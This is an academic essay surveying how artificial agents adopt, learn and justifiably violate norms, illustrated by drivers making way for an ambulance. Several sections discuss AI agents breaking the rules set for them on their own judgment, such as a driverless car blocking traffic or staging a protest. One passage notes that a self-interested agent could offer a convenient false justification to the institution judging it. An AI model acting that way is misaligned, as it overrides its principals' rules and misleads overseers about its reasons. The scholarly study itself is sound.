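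The threshold of 0.4 is stricter than the earlier one of 0.2, which applied to an unselfish Anna deciding whether to add her own move when Ben's behaviour was fixed. The threshold of 0.4 applies to a policy for both drivers, judged before either knows how they will see the situation, so it includes the times when Ben follows the plan and Anna does not. If Anna leaves those times out, because she already knows that she is reasoning as a team member, the plan is worth 6*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 8*w* − 2, and the threshold falls to 0.25. When *w* is 0.3, a driver who has already thought of moving would expect it to do some good, but moving is a bad policy for the pair, so Bacharach's team reasoners, who go by the policy, stay.

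They also need to know *w*. Bacharach assumes that coming to see a problem as "ours" gives a player a sense of how likely others are to see it the same way. That is plausible for colleagues, but two strangers at a traffic light could both badly misjudge that likelihood.

Pacuit and Roy give the formal version, which Bacharach called an unreliable team interaction. It specifies the agents, their actions, the possible teams, a payoff function for each team, and a probability distribution over which team each agent is acting for. An ordinary game is the special case in which every team has one member. This notation can represent Anna acting for the pair while Ben acts for himself, which neither payoff table could.

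### Who belongs to "we"?

The calculation assumed that the team's objective includes the patient. A team of two that counted only its own losses would stay. Bacharach expected people to think as "we" mainly when they are stuck in an equilibrium and another outcome would be better for all of them. The drivers at the junction are not in that situation, because they lose by moving. He also expected a team to follow the Pareto criterion, which does not settle whether the drivers should move.

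The economist Robert Sugden, whose theory of team reasoning rivals Bacharach's, would object to the plan itself. In his theory, teams exist for mutual advantage and nobody should end up worse off by joining. Members act only when they have reason to believe the others will too. Sugden's drivers would stay whatever the value of *w*, unless "we" meant all road users over many years. Any of them could be the patient one day, so on the earlier numbers each could expect to gain if everyone made way. They would still need assurance about the others, which Gold notes could come from public commitments or long experience of how people behave. Bacharach's theory suits a single emergency better because it allows a team's objective to leave some members worse off and lets members act without that assurance.

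### Which frame should an agent adopt?

The theory of team reasoning covers what follows once an agent has a frame but has no rule for choosing one. Bacharach holds that frames come from involuntary psychological processes, so the standards of practical reasoning don't apply to them. Sugden holds that there is no objective answer to how a problem should be framed. Gold observes that most research on framing assumes there is a correct way to frame a decision, yet as of 2014 no theory could identify it. The earlier complaint that payoff terms can fit any behaviour therefore applies to frames too, since one can say that Anna had the "we" frame if she moves and lacked it if she stays.

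The question is partly empirical. Blomberg and Petersson cite experiments that prompted people to identify with a group through shared community membership, a common fate or face-to-face discussion. Researchers can vary these conditions, as they can Bicchieri's expectations, and see whether cooperation changes. Blomberg and Petersson knew of no test of Bacharach's own suggestion that interdependence is enough to trigger the frame.

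They also argue that people have some indirect control over how they see a situation. Somebody who knows that a drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit can learn to switch between the two. Similarly, a driver who has once thought of a blocked ambulance as a problem for all the cars in front of it may find it easier to do so again. Addressing people together can also help, because a demand such as "You must clear the road!" draws attention to what they can do as a group. A siren may have the same effect, whatever its legal status.

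Gold's account of framing also helps explain why somebody doesn't move. A person has to notice a feature, see it as relevant to the choice, and then act on it. A shopper may not notice where an orange was grown, may notice and not care, or may care and buy it anyway. Similarly, Ben may have missed the siren, heard it but thought it was meant for the cars behind him, or known he should move and lost his nerve. In the second case, he needs an explanation, and a horn would not help.

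None of this shows which frame is right. Blomberg and Petersson accept that there is no neutral standpoint from which to compare the answers to "What should I do?" and "What should we do?", although other philosophers who write about collective duties disagree. The philosopher John Broome offers a partial test, arguing that a description of a decision should separate two outcomes whenever some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one. By that standard, a frame can leave out the colour of the ambulance but not the patient. Applying the test requires already knowing which differences justify a preference, and Gold notes that Broome says little more about that.

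The designer of a driverless car could program it to treat every siren as a problem for all the vehicles nearby. The designer would then have chosen the frame for the car, and the car would still use it on the film set.

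## How does an agent come to adopt a norm?

A designer can build norms into a driverless car, but a person who moves to a new city has to learn the local norms by watching and listening. Suppose Anna moves to a city where the law forbids crossing the stop line on red, but drivers do it anyway to let ambulances through. For Anna to cross the line because she thinks drivers ought to, she must first adopt that norm.

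### From a regularity to an action

Her path has four steps:

1. Recognition: she sees drivers cross the line for ambulances and suspects that there is a norm.
2. Normative belief: she believes that drivers here ought to make way, even on red.
3. Normative goal: she wants to make way because of the norm.
4. Action: an ambulance comes up behind her and she crosses.

Anna can fail at any step. A regularity in behaviour doesn't establish a norm. In an example from Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, which Rauwolf and colleagues cite in their work on normative awareness, people throw their rubbish out of the window, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. Anna may also have the belief without the goal, as a tourist might, or have the goal but fail to act on it because she fears the fine.

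Conte and Castelfranchi, together with Frank Dignum, developed an account of "autonomous norm acceptance". Criado Pacheco's doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, sets out their argument. A norm can influence what an agent does only by producing an intention, and it can produce one only if the agent adopts the norm as one of its goals. An autonomous agent therefore has to decide whether to accept a norm it has recognised, and later whether to comply on a particular occasion. It may accept a norm and still violate it, because it cannot comply or because the norm conflicts with a more important goal.

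On this account a norm is a mental object that the agent has beliefs and goals about. A constraint on behaviour would be simpler, but it leaves open what happens after a violation, how to represent a permission, and how norms change, as Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) point out in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*. An agent also needs the norm itself to judge other people. Criado Pacheco describes a design by Dorian Gaertner that translates norms into intentions. If Anna had only an intention to stay behind the line, she would have no basis for thinking that Ben ought to stay behind it too.

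### BOID: a fixed order of motives

Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention design, in which an agent uses its beliefs to choose some of its desires and commits to them as intentions. BOID, which Jan Broersen and others introduced in 2001, adds obligations as a fourth component. Each component contains if-then rules. The agent starts from what it observes and applies the rules in order of priority, skipping any that contradict what it has already concluded.

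Suppose Anna wants the patient to live, and her order is beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires. At the junction she reasons as follows:

1. Belief: if there is a siren behind me, an ambulance is waiting. She concludes that an ambulance is waiting.
2. Obligation: if the light is red, do not cross. She concludes that she will stay.
3. Intention: she has none that applies.
4. Desire: if an ambulance is waiting, cross. This contradicts her conclusion in step 2, so she skips it.

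Anna stays. If desires came before obligations, she would apply the desire, skip the obligation and cross.

Different orders produce different types of agent. A "realistic" agent puts beliefs first. An agent that doesn't is prone to wishful thinking. Anna, for example, might conclude that there is no ambulance because she would rather there weren't one. An agent is "social" if its obligations overrule its desires and "selfish" if the reverse is true. Intentions are ranked too, so if Anna had already exchanged nods with Ben and therefore intended to cross, she would cross under any order that put intentions above obligations.

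Here is how the social and selfish types behave at the junction and on an empty road at three in the morning, when Anna wants to get home:

| | Empty road at night | Ambulance waiting |
|---|---|---|
| **"Social": obligations first** | Waits | Stays |
| **"Selfish": desires first** | Drives on | Crosses |

The labels fit the empty road, but at the junction the "selfish" Anna helps the patient, because BOID sorts motives by the component they belong to, regardless of whom they benefit. Neither order makes her both wait on the empty road and cross for the ambulance. The designer can get both behaviours by adding an obligation to cross for ambulances and ranking it above the stop-line rule, but the exception then comes from the designer.

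Criado Pacheco objects that a fixed order makes an agent treat norms the same way in all circumstances, and that BOID assumes that obligations are valid. BOID can therefore represent what an adopted norm does, but not how or why the agent adopted it. Some related designs give agents even less choice. NoA agents have no goals apart from their obligations, and Normative KGP agents always let norms override their goals.

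### EMIL-A: adopt unless there is a reason not to

EMIL-A, an architecture for simulating how norms emerge and spread, covers the earlier steps. Its norm recogniser takes in what other agents do and what they ask for, and can turn either into a normative belief. This belief has three parts. Anna would believe that there is a norm of making way, that it applies to her as a driver, and that people approve of those who follow it or penalise those who don't.

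The agent stores its norms and ranks them by salience, meaning how prominent and active each norm seems to be in the group. Salience rises when people comply with the norm, appeal to it or penalise others for breaking it. It falls when people violate the norm, especially if nobody reacts. The agent learns more about the norm from a penalty that also expresses disapproval than from one that only makes the violator worse off.

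In Anna's new city, each driver who crosses for an ambulance complies with the custom and violates the stop-line rule. If nobody objects, the custom becomes more salient and the rule less so. EMIL-A can therefore derive a ranking of the two norms, whereas input/output logic needed somebody to supply one. But the ranking reflects only how the group behaves. In a city where drivers routinely block ambulances, the same mechanism would rank the stop-line rule higher.

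EMIL agents accept a norm they have recognised "unless there are good reasons not to". According to Criado Pacheco, the designers do not explain what those reasons are, and in practice the agents seem to accept every norm they recognise. The agents also originally obeyed those norms without considering their own motives, but a later version compared the expected utility of complying with that of violating.

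That version, EMIL-I-A, can also internalise a norm, so that following it becomes an end in itself. It does so when the norm is salient enough and several cost-benefit calculations have given the same result. The agent then stops calculating and complies automatically, which plausibly explains why someone waits at an empty junction at night. In a simulated market for web services, agents that could internalise norms cooperated more than agents that relied on calculation alone, and adapted better to unpredictable changes.

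Internalisation is reversible, and the agent starts deliberating again if a norm's salience drops or norms conflict. The designers give the example of a driver who has stopped at a red light when a police officer waves her on. She has to interrupt a habit and decide which instruction takes priority, much as the driverless cars in Austin needed to do.

### Learning norms from what people give up

EMIL-A's salience is a weighted tally of social cues. Another approach is to estimate how probable each possible norm is, given what people have done. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan, does this in a Markov game, a game that several agents play over many steps. At each step the world is in some state and every agent chooses an action. The state and the actions determine the probability of each possible next state,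 and each agent receives a reward that depends on what happened.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add two things to the game: each agent's probabilities for which norms everyone is following, and a cost to the agent of violating a norm. For an action that violates one possible norm, the agent's adjusted reward is

reward − (probability that the norm is in force × cost of violating it)

A learner assumes that others know the norms and take them into account while pursuing their own interests. If someone acts against their own interests, a norm may explain it.

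The learner also assumes that people usually choose actions that pay well, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. At the junction, without a norm of making way, staying is worth 0 to a driver and moving is worth −2, so a driver moves with probability

*e*⁻² / (1 + *e*⁻²) ≈ 0.12

Now suppose there is such a norm, and violating it costs a driver 4. Staying is then worth −4, and the probability of moving rises to about 0.88. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners start by giving each norm a probability of 0.05. If Anna does the same and sees one driver cross, Bayes' rule gives

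(0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12) ≈ 0.28

A second driver raises the probability to 0.74 and a third raises it to 0.955, above the 0.95 threshold at which agents in some of the experiments started to comply. A driver who stays put would cancel out the effect of one who crossed.

The experiments took place in a simulated orchard. Agents ate apples, which grew back faster where more apples were left and more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, they didn't take apples from each other's territory, and an agent in the role of cleaner had to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them and had to work out which of 68 possible norms were in force.

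The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can take millions. By the end it had accepted 83% of the norms in force, on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were in force. Some of the errors were near-duplicates of real norms, and others came from coincidence. Because regular cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden. It also tended to miss the farmers' obligation to pay cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence that no such norm existed.

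The agents' total reward kept rising under the norms, whereas the apple fields soon dried up without them. Cleaning the river clearly helped, but bans on picking apples where few were left had little effect.

When agents died and newcomers replaced them, a ban on overpicking lasted even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Obligations applied only to agents in a particular role, so a newcomer might have just one other agent to learn from. In this experiment, agents also drew a new set of norms to follow every ten steps, and often abandoned a task halfway through. A similar difference could arise on real roads. Newcomers see drivers stop at red lights every day but seldom see an ambulance stuck behind stopped cars, so a community that learned only by watching might keep the rule about stopping and forget the custom of making way.

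### What watching cannot reveal

More observation would not always help an agent identify a norm. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, consider a newcomer who knows that one of several sets of norms is in force and has to work out which. In their example, customers request goods from a producer that can serve only one of them at a time. Possible norms include serving customers in a fixed rotation and serving whoever asked first. If everyone always asks again as soon as they can, these two norms produce the same order of service forever. Huang and colleagues prove that a newcomer who can only make requests and watch can never tell them apart.

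A newcomer who can cancel a request and make it again can find out whether the norm is "first come, first served" or a fixed rotation. Under "first come, first served", the newcomer loses their place and other customers get served in between, but in a fixed rotation they keep their place. The newcomer still has to think of trying this. Checking whether a newcomer will recognise the norms *whatever* they do is computationally easy. Checking whether *some* way of acting would reveal the norms is PSPACE-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

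Anna also can't distinguish "stay behind the line on red" from "stay behind the line on red unless an ambulance is waiting" until an ambulance comes. Until then, both norms lead to the same behaviour, so Bayesian updating doesn't change their relative probabilities, and she can't summon an ambulance to test them. If she sees a driver cross the line for an ambulance, she can't tell from the crossing alone whether the driver was following a rule with an exception or breaking a rule for a good reason. To find out, she would have to ask or see how other people react.

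### Learning from other people's reactions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments, but note that a sanction can be both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) gave agents emotional reactions as well. In its simulation, 400 agents needed food from a shop and could either queue or push in. Agents who saw somebody push in felt negative emotions, and the offender could feel something like shame. Agents chose what to do by weighing the likely consequences, which were amplified by the emotions around them.

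The emotional agents complied with the queuing norm 99% of the time, compared with 88% for agents that used sanctions without emotions. The norm also became established after about 100 steps instead of 1,500. On average, 54 of the emotional agents died, compared with 169 of the others, many of whom starved in the queue while other agents pushed in. The emotional agents waited longer, about 9 steps instead of 2.6, partly because fewer deaths meant longer queues.

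Emotions may not fully explain the result, since the agents that had them also took more account of the consequences of breaking the norm. Jumping the queue also provoked the same disapproval whether the offender was starving or merely impatient, so an agent could learn from these reactions that queue-jumping is wrong, but not when it might be excusable.

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* tests subtler signals in a simulated pandemic. Healthy agents who met a sick one in public could force it into quarantine, tell it that it risked a penalty, or hint at disapproval, for example by being cold towards it. The agents treated a hint as a warning with 30% of the weight of an actual penalty. These were the averages once each simulated society had settled down:

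| Signals | Healthy | Dead | Infected agents staying home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46% | 41% | 61% |
| **Quarantine only** | 78% | 20% | 96% |
| **Quarantine and explicit messages** | 76% | 21% | 95% |
| **Quarantine and expressed emotions** | 67% | 29% | 95% |
| **Quarantine, emotions and hints** | 98% | 2% | 99% |

The researchers kept the overall chance of a signal the same in the four societies that had signals, so hints did not do better simply by being more frequent. But the agents always signalled honestly and always understood one another's signals, whereas a horn behind Anna could mean either that she should move or that she should not.

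In the society with hints, 94% of agents also got vaccinated, although nobody had told them to. This counts as an emergent norm under the study's definition, which requires more than 90% of agents to do the same thing. By Conte and Castelfranchi's standard, it is only a regularity. The agents had learned that vaccination maximised their payoffs, and the results do not show that they believed anyone ought to do it.

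### Does it matter whether the norm is any good?

Suppose the custom in Anna's new city were to roll forward into the ambulance's path, with each driver again losing 2. After seeing three drivers do it, she would make the same Bayesian calculation and give the norm a probability of 0.955, because the update depends on what drivers give up and not on what happens to the patient. She might still refuse to roll forward, because if she cared about the patient as much as herself, the patient's loss of 10 would outweigh the 4 she would lose by violating the norm. But she would then be violating a norm she had accepted, since the harm to the patient did not count against accepting it.

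EMIL-A has the same weakness, since a harmful norm becomes salient if people follow and enforce it. Reactions from others help only if those people disapprove of the right things. Agents can also adopt harmless but pointless norms. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started a group of agents with no norms, the agents still converged on several, including a ban on moving while facing east. The agents' built-in reluctance to violate norms probably helped to stabilise these norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect that better norms would emerge if agents were more selective about which ones they followed.

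A few designs let an agent consider whom a norm benefits. In Fabiola López y López's architecture, which Criado Pacheco describes, an agent accepts a norm only if it recognises the issuer's authority and has its own reason to accept the norm. One possible reason is that the norm benefits another agent it wants to help, which in Anna's case could be the patient. However, López y López's agents rely on rewards and penalties to motivate compliance. Criado Pacheco objects that agents without information about these have no motive to comply.

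Sindhu Joseph's agents instead accept a norm if it coheres with their other beliefs and goals. Such an agent could reject the custom of blocking ambulances if it already cared about patients, but an agent that didn't care might find nothing wrong with it.

EMIL-A doesn't specify the "good reasons not to" adopt a norm. They could include a test of common welfare, in which an agent refuses any norm that it expects to leave the group worse off. But newcomers often can't see what a norm is for. In the orchard, cleaning the river leaves the cleaner worse off at first and produces apples only later, so a short-sighted newcomer would reject one of the most useful norms. An agent could avoid this mistake by accepting norms by default and dropping those that prove harmful, but it would do some damage before it learned which ones were harmful.

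Even a perfect test for adopting norms would not settle what Anna should do at the junction. The stop-line rule would pass easily because it prevents collisions every day, and she would be right to adopt it. But following it would still be wrong in the case of the ambulance.

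## When is a norm violation justified, and can an agent work it out?

Anna can be right to adopt the stop-line rule and right to break it for the ambulance. To do both, she needs something beyond the rule itself to judge exceptions.

### Norms as means to values

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, look for the justification in the values that norms serve, such as life and safety. They take from the philosopher R. M. Hare the idea that a rule stores the result of earlier moral thinking, so people don't have to repeat it every time. But nobody can foresee every situation. For example, bollards that protect people in a park from vehicles also keep out the ambulance when someone has a heart attack.

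An agent that reasons from values first models the situation, including the joint actions available and the values that each one promotes or demotes. It then decides what it believes about the current state and what other agents will do. Finally, it builds arguments for and against its own options and uses its ordering of values to resolve conflicts between these arguments.

At the junction, Anna might start with two arguments:

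- **A:** Cross, because this will help to save the patient's life.
- **B:** Stay, because crossing may cost money.

Each argument attacks the other. An attack succeeds only if the attacking argument's value ranks at least as high as the value of the argument it attacks. If Anna ranks life above money, A defeats B and B's attack on A fails, so she crosses. A driver who ranks money above life stays. Bench-Capon and Modgil call an ordering of values an "audience", because an argument that persuades one listener may not persuade another.

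### Passing an obstacle

Their main example concerns the British rule of driving on the left, which prevents collisions and keeps traffic moving. A driver finds a stationary obstacle in her lane while another car approaches in the other lane. Both cars could stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. The values at stake are each driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians. These are the main outcomes:

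| The driver's action | Oncoming car continues or slows | Oncoming car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue or slow down** | She hits the obstacle | She hits the obstacle |
| **Stop** | She loses progress | She loses progress |
| **Change lane** | Head-on collision | The other driver loses progress |
| **Mount the pavement** | Pedestrians at risk | Pedestrians at risk |

If she keeps left, she loses her progress and perhaps her safety, the values the rule is meant to serve, so she has reason to consider breaking it. If a car is coming, she could change lane and trust the other driver to stop, but a driver who ranks safety above progress won't rely on that, so she stops and waits. If no car is coming, she can change lane without endangering anyone. Mounting the pavement would also get her past the obstacle, but somebody might be walking there. She can use the same reasoning to decide both whether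 to break the rule and how.

Few people would call this driver a lawbreaker. But *When and How to Violate Norms*, an earlier paper by Bench-Capon and Modgil that uses the same example, counts any departure from the main rule as a violation, even when the law makes an exception for it. Their account therefore does not distinguish a driver who uses a legal exception from Anna, who has none.

On this account, Anna's crossing is justified if she expects Ben to move and ranks the patient's life above a fine. But crossing on red also creates a small risk of a fatal crash with the crossing traffic, which gives her a third argument:

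- **C:** Stay, because crossing endangers other drivers' lives.

A and C appeal to the same value, so each defeats the other and Anna can defend either conclusion. The method guarantees a single answer only if no arguments with the same value attack one another in a circle. She could break the tie by ranking the patient's life above the other drivers' lives, but Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that it should not matter whose life is at stake. The relevant difference is that the patient is in great danger and the other drivers are in very little. An ordering of values cannot express this, and Bench-Capon and Modgil leave the degree to which an action promotes a value to future work. They allow an agent to calculate expected values when it is unsure what others will do, but Anna would then need numbers on a common scale, like the 10 and the 2 in the payoff tables.

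### Reasons that a court might accept

Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, start from the reasons an agent might give for breaking a norm, and look at how similar reasons have fared in court. They prefer case law to surveys because a survey presents people with short, abstract stories, whereas lawyers argue over real cases for days or weeks. They give these examples of reasons for a driverless car:

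- **Interests of the people it serves:** it drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash that would injure its passenger.
- **Values of the people it serves:** it drives without headlights at night to hide its passenger's movements from nosy neighbours.
- **Public interest:** it stops another vehicle from merging so that an ambulance can get through, although it has no authority to block anyone.
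- **Protest:** it blocks a foreign dignitary's path because of human rights violations in the dignitary's country.

Besides having a reason of the right kind, a defensible action should pass three standards that Singh and Singh adapt from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which they call objective, subjective and practical validity. For the car on the wrong side of the road, they ask whether a collision was really imminent (objective), whether the car believed that it was (subjective), and whether it was wise in that traffic to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one (practical).

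Courts have accepted some norm violations. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm had tied their boat to a stranger's dock. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that this was not trespass because necessity justified it. The Supreme Court of California went further in *Tarasoff* (1976). A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist told the campus police but did not warn the woman or her parents, and the patient killed her. The court held that the therapist could be liable for failing to warn them, even though a warning would have broken confidentiality.

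The duty to break a rule has limits, however. Singh and Singh infer from another case, *Palsgraf*, that nobody has to deviate from a norm if they could not have foreseen the harm of following it. If Ben has not heard the siren, he is not at fault for staying.

They turn each reason into an argument scheme, which is a pattern of reasoning with questions that can defeat it. For the public interest, Anna's version would be:

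1. Anna ought to promote the public interest.
2. One way for her to do so is to cross the line.
3. So she should cross the line.

She must then ask whether crossing would be objectively, subjectively and practically valid. The scheme doesn't supply the answers. Singh and Singh suggest that designers could tailor the questions to each domain, refer difficult cases to people, or train a program on past decisions.

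The second premise causes trouble at the junction, because crossing helps the patient only if Ben crosses too. If Anna has good evidence that he will, and he doesn't, she passes the subjective test even though her crossing did not objectively help. Singh and Singh note that officials may overlook speeding to a hospital, even if the driver only believes there is an emergency, as long as nobody else is harmed. That leniency would cover Anna's useless crossing. They leave open how a group's deviation relates to its members' deviations.

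Their evidence is also weakest for reasons like Anna's. As examples of the public interest, they cite smoking bans on aircraft, French dress codes and a Canadian rule that kept non-citizens from practising law. All three concern which rules an authority may impose, and none involves somebody breaking a rule for the public's benefit. One explanation is that the clearest cases never reach a judge because police officers waive them.

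Some of the other judgments prove less than they seem to. Singh and Singh cite the boxer Muhammad Ali's refusal to fight in Vietnam as an example of justified protest. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the draft board had not explain­ed why it denied him an exemption, and it did not rule on whether his protest was justified. Singh and Singh also use the Masterpiece Cakeshop case to show that a baker's values do not justify refusing to serve a gay couple. But the Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018 because state officials had been hostile to his religion, and it left open whether his values could justify the refusal.

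Singh and Singh consider interests the easiest reason to build into an agent, because designers can represent them as utilities. They consider values harder to compute, and the public interest harder still because it requires social intelligence. Protest seemed to them beyond the methods of the time because it requires analyzing a society's past and future. Anna's reason would therefore be one of the two hardest, but this may overstate the difficulty of her case, because an agent can know that patients should reach hospital without a general theory of the public interest.

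### Four kinds of disobedience

Anna also has to think about how the authorities will treat her. Slavkovik and colleagues, whose distinction between norms and constraints came up earlier, classify deliberate violations by the agent's reasons and by its attitude to being seen and punished:

| Type | Example | Wants to be seen? | Attitude to the sanction | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
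| **Direct disobedience** | A taxi speeds to arrive sooner | No | Hopes to avoid it | Punish, and review the monitoring |
| **Justified exception** | A taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Indifferent | Expects a waiver | Record the breach and waive the sanction |
| **Civil disobedience** | Activists post banned images to change the ban | Yes | Accepts it | Punish, and consider reform |
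| **Trolling** | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | Yes | Wants it | Punish, and ignore as a call for reform |

The institution handles each event in three stages:

1. **Monitor:** it works out which norms applied and which ones the agent broke. If the agent offers a justification, the institution checks it and decides whether its enforcement policy permits a waiver.
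2. **Classify:** it assigns any remaining breach to exactly one type. It also has a category for unintentional violations, where the agent may have an excuse.
3. **Respond:** it applies the treatment for that type.

The list of norms is separate from the enforcement policy, so the institution can waive Anna's fine without deleting the rule or pretending she obeyed it. The record shows both the breach and the waiver, which Delgrande's convention in deontic logic did not allow.

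Anna doesn't hide, she can justify her crossing and she hopes to escape the fine, so her violation looks like a justified exception. But the institution counts it as one only if its policy permits a waiver. Her crossing would qualify in Zurich, where the city tells drivers not to expect a fine for making way. If a British police force accepted her account but had no power to waive the fine, her crossing would not qualify. Since she has offered neither an excuse nor a protest, the institution would put her in the remaining category, direct disobedience, with drivers who jump the light to save time. The classification therefore depends on what the institution is willing to forgive, which may differ from what is justified.

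The philosopher Bernard Gert, whom Slavkovik and colleagues cite, offers a standard that doesn't depend on any institution. A violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial, reasonable people would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. Slavkovik and colleagues consider the violation strongly justifiable in the case of the taxi with the sick passenger. German motorists and British officials give opposite advice, so the violation in Anna's case may be only weakly justifiable, unless the British officials would answer differently about this particular patient.

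### Weighing the reasons

To decide whether to disobey, an agent in this model compares its options in pairs. Slavkovik and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Chris Tucker the idea that a reason can have two separate weights. Its *justifying* weight measures how strongly it supports choosing an option. Its *requiring* weight measures how strongly it counts against choosing the alternative. For options *a* and *b*:

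- *a* is acceptable if the justifying weight for *a* is at least as large as the requiring weight for *b*.
- *a* is required if the requiring weight for *a* is larger than the justifying weight for *b*.

Their example is a social media platform that bans images of female nipples. The ban also catches videos that teach women to check for breast cancer, and pictures that make breastfeeding more accepted. An activist considers posting such an image openly as a protest. These are the weights when she compares that with obeying the ban:

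| Reason | Justifying | Requiring |
|---|---|---|
| *For civil disobedience* | | |
| Public health | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure for reform | 3 | 2 |
| Taking an open stance | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** |
| *For obeying* | | |
| Avoiding a ban | 2 | 2 |
| Preserving general compliance | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** |

Civil disobedience is acceptable because 8 is at least 3, and required because 5 is more than 4. The activist also compares it with posting the image discreetly and hoping that nobody notices. Civil disobedience passes both tests again, by 6 to 4 on the first and 4 to 3 on the second.

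A small change in the weights would overturn the verdict that she *must* protest. If public health had a requiring weight of 1 instead of 2, the total would fall from 5 to 4 and no longer exceed the 4 for obeying. Both options would then be acceptable, and the agent would choose between them using a third set of weights, which rank them by how attractive they are.

Giving each reason two weights allows an act to be permissible but not obligatory, a distinction that a single score for each option could not draw in this way. At the junction, suppose the patient's need has a justifying weight of 6 and a requiring weight of 4. On the other side, the stop-line rule has a justifying weight of 2 and a requiring weight of 3, and Anna's own risk has weights of 3 and 0, since she may choose to accept it. She may cross because the justifying weight for crossing, 6, is at least the total requiring weight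 for staying, 3. She doesn't have to cross because the requiring weight for crossing, 4, is less than the total justifying weight for staying, 5. If the city promises not to fine her and the justifying weight of her own risk drops to 1, the total justifying weight for staying falls to 3, and she must cross.

The weights don't account for Ben's choice, though. If he stays, the patient's need gives Anna no reason to cross, so she has to predict what he will do before she can fill in the table.

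### Who sets the ordering and the weights?

I invented Anna's weights, and Slavkovik and colleagues chose the activist's to illustrate the method.

 Neither set has any authority over someone who would choose different numbers.

Bench-Capon and Modgil propose extracting an ordering of values from court decisions, which often show which values a judge put first, and from stories that teach a moral. They reject statistical learning from large sets of cases because it finds common rules, while the agent needs guidance on rare exceptions.

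But stories can disagree. In Aesop's fable, an ant works all summer while a grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to feed it. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, a father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance. Bench-Capon and Modgil represent both with the same model, in which someone with food decides whether to help someone who chose not to work. If the ant refuses for its own pleasure, they consider the refusal immoral because the ant ranks a minor value of its own above another creature's life. If the refusal promotes justice, they find it defensible. The action and its result are the same in both cases, so an agent that is allowed to choose which value to cite can make a bad ordering of values look respectable. Anna could likewise describe staying behind the line as avoiding a fine or as respecting the law.

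Using the law as a source of values creates a further problem. If British courts followed the Highway Code's advice, an agent that learned its values from them would rank obeying a red light above making way for an ambulance. It would then find no justification for breaking the rule, even though the law may be mistaken in this case.

Another option, from Alcaraz's thesis, is to give each stakeholder an "avatar", a program that argues about whether a norm applies. For a rule against stopping on the road, one avatar argues for an exception for taxis, then withdraws it for off-duty taxis. This spreads the designer's power among several parties, but somebody still has to decide who gets an avatar. The avatars also judge actions only by their consequences, so Anna could not defend a useless crossing by saying it had been likely to work.

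The planning agents in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) reason about penalties and can choose a non-compliant plan for a high-stakes goal when no compliant plan exists. But penalties don't provide a public scale for judging violations, because a penalty measures what the agent will lose by violating a norm. Singh and Singh argue that the legitimacy of a violation should determine the sanction, not the other way round.

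### Can the institution trust a justification?

Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly treats the institution as infallible, and they leave appeals for future work. This assumption matters most for civil disobedience, where the institution judges a protest against its own rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention Gandhi and Mandela as people whose violations the authorities did not condone.

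The institution can also be too trusting. At a minimum, it accepts a justification that is relevant, fits the agent's account of what happened, and does not contradict reliable evidence. A driverless car that crosses on red to save time while an ambulance happens to be nearby could give the same justification as Anna, and the camera would show the same picture. Slavkovik and colleagues want agents to consider the institution's likely response when they choose what to do, but the same information would help a self-interested agent pick a convenient excuse.

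Singh and Singh's subjective test is aimed at this kind of pretence, since it concerns what the agent believed and intended. Evidence of those beliefs and intentions is hard to get. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that the institution doesn't know how the agent works internally. The manufacturer could inspect the car, but would have an interest in defending it.

A related proposal includes some protection against false claims. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider machines that break secrecy to report wrongdoing by the company that made them, a kind of violation missing from the four types. To be protected, a report must come from an agent with privileged access to the information, make a serious and consistent allegation, and go through an authorised channel. It normally goes to the company's compliance office first, though urgent reports can go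 straight to an auditor or regulator. The institution gives the reporter a pseudonym and logs every attempt to look up the reporter's identity. These checks work when there is time to investigate, but Anna has a few seconds, so an institution can check her reasons only afterwards.

This work does not show how often such a system would reach the right verdict. Slavkovik and colleagues did not test theirs, arguing that a toy system in a narrow domain would reveal no more than conceptual analysis does. They may be right about a toy system, but they could have given several people the same cases and measured how often those people agreed on the type and the weights. Bench-Capon and Modgil also rely on worked examples. Singh and Singh have real judgments, but they did not test whether an agent using their schemes would reach the same results. In contrast, Yehia and colleagues simulated agents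 that may break a rule only if doing so is necessary and proportionate and there is no alternative.

### The case for strict compliance

Given these problems, a designer might prefer a car that always obeys. Drivers with a green light rely on the cars at the red light to wait. Slavkovik and colleagues favour agents that can disobey, but they concede in their whistleblowing paper that systems without this option are clearer and more precise.

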